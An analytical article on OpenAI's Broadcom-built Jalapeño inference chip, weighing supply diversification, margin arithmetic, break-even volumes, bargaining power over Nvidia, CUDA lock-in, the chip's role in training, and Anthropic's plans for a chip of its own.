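Cerebras makes a processor the size of a dinner plate from most of a silicon wafer. The chip holds the model's weights in on-chip SRAM, which makes decode very fast. In January 2026, OpenAI and Cerebras announced an agreement for 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras hardware, its first production model to run on chips other than Nvidia's.

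Jalapeño may compete more directly with Cerebras than with Nvidia. OpenAI advertised more than 1,000 tokens a second per user for Codex-Spark, which runs on Cerebras chips. In August's demonstration on Jalapeño, the internal model with the same nickname produced about 830. If Jalapeño can approach Cerebras's speed while serving many users at once, OpenAI has less reason to buy a separate chip for fast answers.

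The table shows what the companies have announced and how far delivery has progressed. The Trainium figure comes from the February agreement with Amazon, described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI raises $110B at $730B valuation, expands AWS and Nvidia partnerships* (2026).

| Supplier | Announced for OpenAI | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 12 GW through 2030, or 16 GW with all of the Ohio campus | Older systems already run at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; Ohio starts in 2028 |
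| Broadcom (OpenAI's own chips) | 10 GW by the end of 2029, of which 1.3 GW is under contract for 2027 | Broadcom has shipped the first chips; OpenAI plans to start using them by the end of 2026 |
| AMD | 6 GW over several generations | First gigawatt due from the second half of 2026 |
| Amazon (Trainium) | 2 GW | Part of it depends on Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027 |
| Cerebras | 0.75 GW through 2028 | In use since February 2026 |

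Nvidia puts OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at 12 gigawatts. The letter of intent, the February deal and the Ohio lease add up to 23 gigawatts, so the announcements must overlap or the later ones must have partly replaced the first.

If every company delivered in full, Nvidia would supply 39% to 46% of the power in the table and OpenAI's own designs 29% to 33%. That would be a large change from near-total reliance on Nvidia. But these shares are a poor guide to the next year or two, when Nvidia's systems are in service and most of Jalapeño's production is still to come.

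### Supply

Jalapeño gives OpenAI another source of inference chips if Nvidia's are late or have a design fault, or if Nvidia gives other customers priority. It protects OpenAI much less against a shortage at TSMC or the memory makers, because Jalapeño and Nvidia's chips both depend on them.

Nvidia also has a stronger position with those suppliers. Its commitments to buy from them rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Broadcom has secured enough supply for about $115 billion of AI chip sales in its 2027 financial year. The gap is wider than these figures suggest because Broadcom's is measured in sales rather than purchase costs, though Nvidia's commitments may cover a longer period. Jalapeño therefore adds to OpenAI's chip supply only to the extent that Broadcom can obtain factory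 capacity that Nvidia has not already reserved.

Power and buildings are also a constraint, and in this respect OpenAI has become more dependent on Nvidia since Jalapeño's launch. The first phase in Ohio reserves 4.25 gigawatts for Nvidia's hardware, more than three times the Jalapeño capacity under contract for 2027. OpenAI could not install Jalapeño's successors there even if they were clearly better, though it has more freedom at its own campus in Georgia.

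Jalapeño will therefore add little to OpenAI's supply before late 2027. It could add a lot by 2029 if Broadcom delivers most of the 10 gigawatts and OpenAI finds space for the hardware.

### Price and the two suppliers' margins

Ho told Lorica that the chip project began when Altman and Brockman were looking for ways to lower the cost of inference. They had talked to many start-ups before they approached him. One obvious way to save was to avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin.

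A seller's gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. If a product costs C to make and the gross margin is m, then

price = C / (1 − m)

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so on average it charges 3.97 times what its products cost to make. Broadcom's semiconductor business had a margin of about 67%, so it charges about 3.03 times cost. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI is trading Nvidia's high margins for Broadcom's "lower (though still high) margins".

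Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt suggests a price of about $14,000 for each Jalapeño chip and its share of the network. At a 67% margin, that hardware costs $4,620 to make. Nvidia would charge about $18,300 for hardware that costs the same to make, so OpenAI saves $4,300, or 24%.

The result is sensitive to Broadcom's margin, and 67% is an average over many products. Its margin on accelerators is probably lower because of the memory in them. If Broadcom's margin on Jalapeño were 55%, the chip would cost $6,300 to make, Nvidia would charge $25,000 for the same hardware, and OpenAI would save 44%.

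Hock Tan has said that Broadcom's accelerators cost less than half as much as GPUs. If both cost the same to make, charging even half of Nvidia's price would require a still lower margin of just under 50%. Tan's figure could also be true if the custom chips are cheaper to make, which is plausible for Jalapeño because it has one compute die and Rubin has two. But a smaller chip also does less work, so OpenAI benefits only if it pays less for the same amount of work.

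Broadcom's margin is now a target for OpenAI. For hardware that costs $4,620 to make, a partner willing to accept a 50% margin would charge $9,240, which is $4,760 less than Broadcom charges. Switching from Broadcom to such a partner would save slightly more per chip than switching from Nvidia to Broadcom did. OpenAI would have to weigh that saving against the delay and risk of changing partners.

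### How many chips pay for the design

The number of chips needed to recover the fixed cost of designing one is

break-even volume = fixed cost / saving per unit of equal work

The saving per Jalapeño chip is the price of enough Nvidia hardware to do the same work, minus the price of the chip. OpenAI has not published the fixed cost, so the table uses $500 million for the design alone and $2 billion for a programme that also includes software, testing and a larger team. It assumes 800,000 Jalapeño chips per gigawatt.

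| Price of Nvidia hardware for the same work | Saving per chip at $14,000 | Break-even at $500 million | Break-even at $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | None | Never | Never |
| $15,000 | $1,000 | 500,000 chips (0.6 GW) | 2 million chips (2.5 GW) |
| $18,300 | $4,300 | 116,000 chips (0.15 GW) | 465,000 chips (0.6 GW) |
| $28,000 | $14,000 | 36,000 chips (0.04 GW) | 143,000 chips (0.2 GW) |

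The third row reflects the difference between the two companies' margins, and the last matches Tan's claim of half the price. In either case, the 1.3 gigawatts under contract for 2027 would easily recover even $2 billion.

The first row is still possible, though. If Jalapeño and Rubin remained about equal in output per dollar, as SemiAnalysis found in August, OpenAI wouldn't recover the design cost through cheaper tokens, no matter how many chips it ordered. But if speculative decoding let Jalapeño handle 1.9 times as many requests, the cost of each would fall by almost half, and the break-even volume would be small.

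The cost gap is also narrower for whole deployments than for chips alone. Anthropic's first gigawatt of TPUs through Broadcom cost $35 billion, compared with the $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia expects in Ohio. These figures don't cover exactly the same equipment, and the systems do different amounts of work, but they suggest a saving of between zero and about 25% per gigawatt.

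OpenAI can also recover the fixed cost through extra output. If Jalapeño did 10% more work than Rubin on the same power, and customers bought all of it, one gigawatt would bring in another $3 billion a year, based on Tan's revenue estimate. That is more than the whole programme costs in the table's expensive case. While power is scarce and demand is high, the chip's efficiency matters more to OpenAI's finances than its price.

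### The threat to buy elsewhere

Having its own chip can help OpenAI pay less for the Nvidia chips it still buys. Suppose Nvidia charges $18,300 for hardware that OpenAI could replace with a $14,000 Jalapeño, plus $1,000 for adapting and testing software. OpenAI then has no reason to pay Nvidia more than $15,000. At that price Nvidia would still have a gross margin of 69%, so it would be better off cutting the price than losing the order.

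Nvidia values its business with OpenAI at roughly $600 billion through 2030, so a price cut of 1% would save OpenAI about $6 billion. A cut of less than a tenth of 1% would pay for a $500 million chip design. These figures are the strongest case for the "pricing discipline" that Friar wants.

Jalapeño cannot replace GPUs in training, but Nvidia may find it hard to limit a discount to inference. OpenAI can use the same GPU for either purpose, so if Nvidia sold GPUs for inference at $15,000 and for training at $18,300, OpenAI would buy them all at the lower price. Nvidia could prevent this by selling different products for the two jobs, or by requiring a large total order for the discount.

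The threat works only if Nvidia fears losing the sale. When supply is short and another customer will pay $18,300, Nvidia loses nothing by refusing OpenAI's offer of $15,000.

Nvidia's latest results suggest it has many such customers. Quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses almost tripled from a year earlier to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. These were the first results since Huang stepped down as chief executive, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is running the company for now.

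Even if the 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño planned for 2027 replaced Nvidia chips gigawatt for gigawatt, Nvidia would lose only $46 billion to $61 billion in sales, or 10% to 13% of a year's revenue at the current rate. The actual loss will probably be far smaller, because OpenAI intends to use Jalapeño in addition to Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's margins show no clear sign of pressure either. Its gross margin was 73.4% a year ago, 75.0% in the quarter to July and 74.8% in the quarter to October. Nvidia expects 71% to 72% in the following quarter. By the formula above, a fall from 74.8% to 71.5% could come from a price cut of about 12% or a 13% rise in production costs. Higher costs are more likely, because memory is scarce and Nvidia's sales are still growing quickly.

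A supplier that won't lower its price may still offer other concessions, such as earlier delivery or help with financing. The Ohio guarantee helps OpenAI with financing. If Nvidia's credit reduced the interest rate on $50 billion of borrowing by two percentage points, the savings would be $1 billion a year. Nvidia agreed to the guarantee eight days before OpenAI published Jalapeño's test results, but the timing does not show that Jalapeño was the reason. OpenAI's size and growth would have made it an attractive customer anyway.

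OpenAI's bargaining position with Nvidia will improve if chips become easier to get. Nvidia would then need OpenAI's orders more, and Jalapeño would be available in larger numbers. A fall in demand for AI would also strengthen OpenAI's position, but it would leave the company with commitments to several suppliers.

### CUDA

CUDA includes a programming language, compilers, libraries of fast kernels and debugging tools, and many engineers have years of experience with it. A company that moves to another accelerator has to replace the parts it uses and check that its models still work. That effort keeps many customers with Nvidia even when another chip is cheaper.

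OpenAI depends on CUDA less than most because it has its own kernel languages and serves few model families, but its code is still not fully portable. Shan and colleagues note that Gluon's commands for Nvidia GPUs correspond to Nvidia's own low-level instructions. A Gluon kernel finely tuned for Rubin therefore needs rewriting for Jalapeño.

Codex reduces the labour needed to adapt a model to a new chip. For example, if 20 engineers would take six months without Codex and two engineers supervising it would take two, the labour would fall from 120 months to four. OpenAI has not published the size of the team that adapted three open-weight models to Jalapeño in two months.

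Shan and colleagues take the speed of that work as evidence that "the CUDA moat is potentially dead". They also note that Rubin taped out a month before Jalapeño, yet OpenAI let them run benchmarks before Nvidia did. They take this as a sign that Nvidia's software is immature, but Nvidia may have had commercial reasons to keep early results private. AMD's trouble with long agent sessions also suggests that CUDA's lead is hard to overcome.

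The conclusion is more convincing for OpenAI than for the whole market. A hospital or a small software company cannot write and test kernels of several thousand lines for every model it uses. Better coding agents may make this possible, and Nvidia's advantage would then weaken for everyone. For now, OpenAI's models run mostly on Nvidia's GPUs, including when they write code for a competing chip.

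CUDA also affects financing, a problem OpenAI cannot solve by writing its own software. Nvidia argues that its systems are easier to rent out and finance because CUDA is so widely used that another tenant could take them over if OpenAI left. Jalapeño racks lack this advantage, so an investor may ask for a higher return before paying for them. If that added two percentage points a year to the cost of financing a $14,000 chip for five years, OpenAI would pay up to $1,400 more, about a third of the $4,300 it saves by avoiding Nvidia's margin.

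### Training

Jalapeño changes OpenAI's reliance on Nvidia least in training. OpenAI did not design the chip for that, and has committed to 2 gigawatts of Rubin systems for training alone. OpenAI also has good reason to train on hardware it has used for years, because a fault in a large run can waste weeks of work.

One part of training does suit an inference chip. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks between weight updates, and this work is mostly decode. If the attempts made up 60% of a run's computing and Jalapeño took them over, OpenAI would need only 40% as much Nvidia capacity for that run.

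The two kinds of chip would have to work closely together. After each update, the training system must send the new weights to the inference chips. A model with 1 TB of weights takes 10 seconds to cross a 100 GB/s connection, which is acceptable if updates happen every ten minutes but wasteful if they happen every 20 seconds. The chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the model generating the attempts behaves slightly differently from the model being trained. Over thousands of updates, these differences can make training unstable.

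Until OpenAI has its own training chip or can train on Google's TPUs, Nvidia could harm it most by raising the price of training chips or delaying their delivery. Without enough of them, OpenAI could not release a new frontier model on schedule, and Jalapeño would have only older models to serve.

### Tan's argument and Nvidia's answer

Tan argues that a company that wants to lead in AI "cannot, should not rely on some other third-party GPU", because the processor is so important to the business. Nvidia has to consider thousands of customers when it decides what its next GPU does well, whereas OpenAI can build Jalapeño's successor around its own unreleased models. Tan also sells the alternative, so a company that takes his advice will rely on Broadcom instead of Nvidia for much of its supply.

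Nvidia's answer starts with total cost. At the Computex trade fair, Huang said it made no sense to choose the wrong architecture just because the chips were cheaper, according to Shan and colleagues. For example, a site might spend $50 on chips and $50 on everything else to produce 100 answers. Chips at half the price would reduce the total to $75, but if they did 30% less work, the site would produce only 70 answers and each would cost 7% more. This argument is strong against a cheap, slow chip but weaker against Jalapeño, which produced more per megawatt than Rubin in SemiAnalysis's comparison.

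Nvidia also releases a new generation about once a year, while OpenAI will need roughly two years to get from Jalapeño to high volumes of its successor. If Nvidia doubled its work per watt every year, a custom chip that started 30% ahead would fall behind in less than five months. Better software can extend Jalapeño's lead, and OpenAI is already planning a third generation. But if Nvidia has a bad year, OpenAI can buy from AMD or Google, while it cannot easily skip a weak generation of its own chip.

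Nvidia's remaining advantage is flexibility. OpenAI can use a GPU for inference during the day and training at night, or move it to a completely new kind of model. Jalapeño can run many language models but has fewer other uses, which affects how much Jalapeño capacity OpenAI should buy. If demand for inference varied between 2 gigawatts at night and 3 gigawatts at midday, the first 2 gigawatts of Jalapeño would always be busy. A third gigawatt would be idle for part of the day unless OpenAI had batch jobs for it, so GPUs would be a better choice for that portion.

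OpenAI's plans are closer to this mixed approach than to Tan's advice. When Axios asked about the company's continuing dependence on Nvidia, Ho said, "We're going to need a lot of compute", and named Jalapeño, Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD as parts of it.

### Anthropic's plans for a chip

Anthropic has reduced its reliance on Nvidia by using Google's and Amazon's chips rather than designing its own. But in August 2026 it confirmed that it was looking to build a chip design effort, Axios reported.

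Anthropic's reasons may differ from OpenAI's. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic's chips but also sell competing AI models, so a chip of its own would give Anthropic an option that neither of them controls. The chip could also help in negotiations. Anthropic has committed $161.2 billion to leasing TPU systems through Broadcom, and saving 1% on a contract of that size would pay for three $500 million chip designs.

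A chip from Anthropic would probably take years to arrive. If it succeeded, Nvidia would face another large customer with an alternative to its chips, which could help OpenAI get better prices. In the meantime, Anthropic would compete with OpenAI for engineers and factory capacity.
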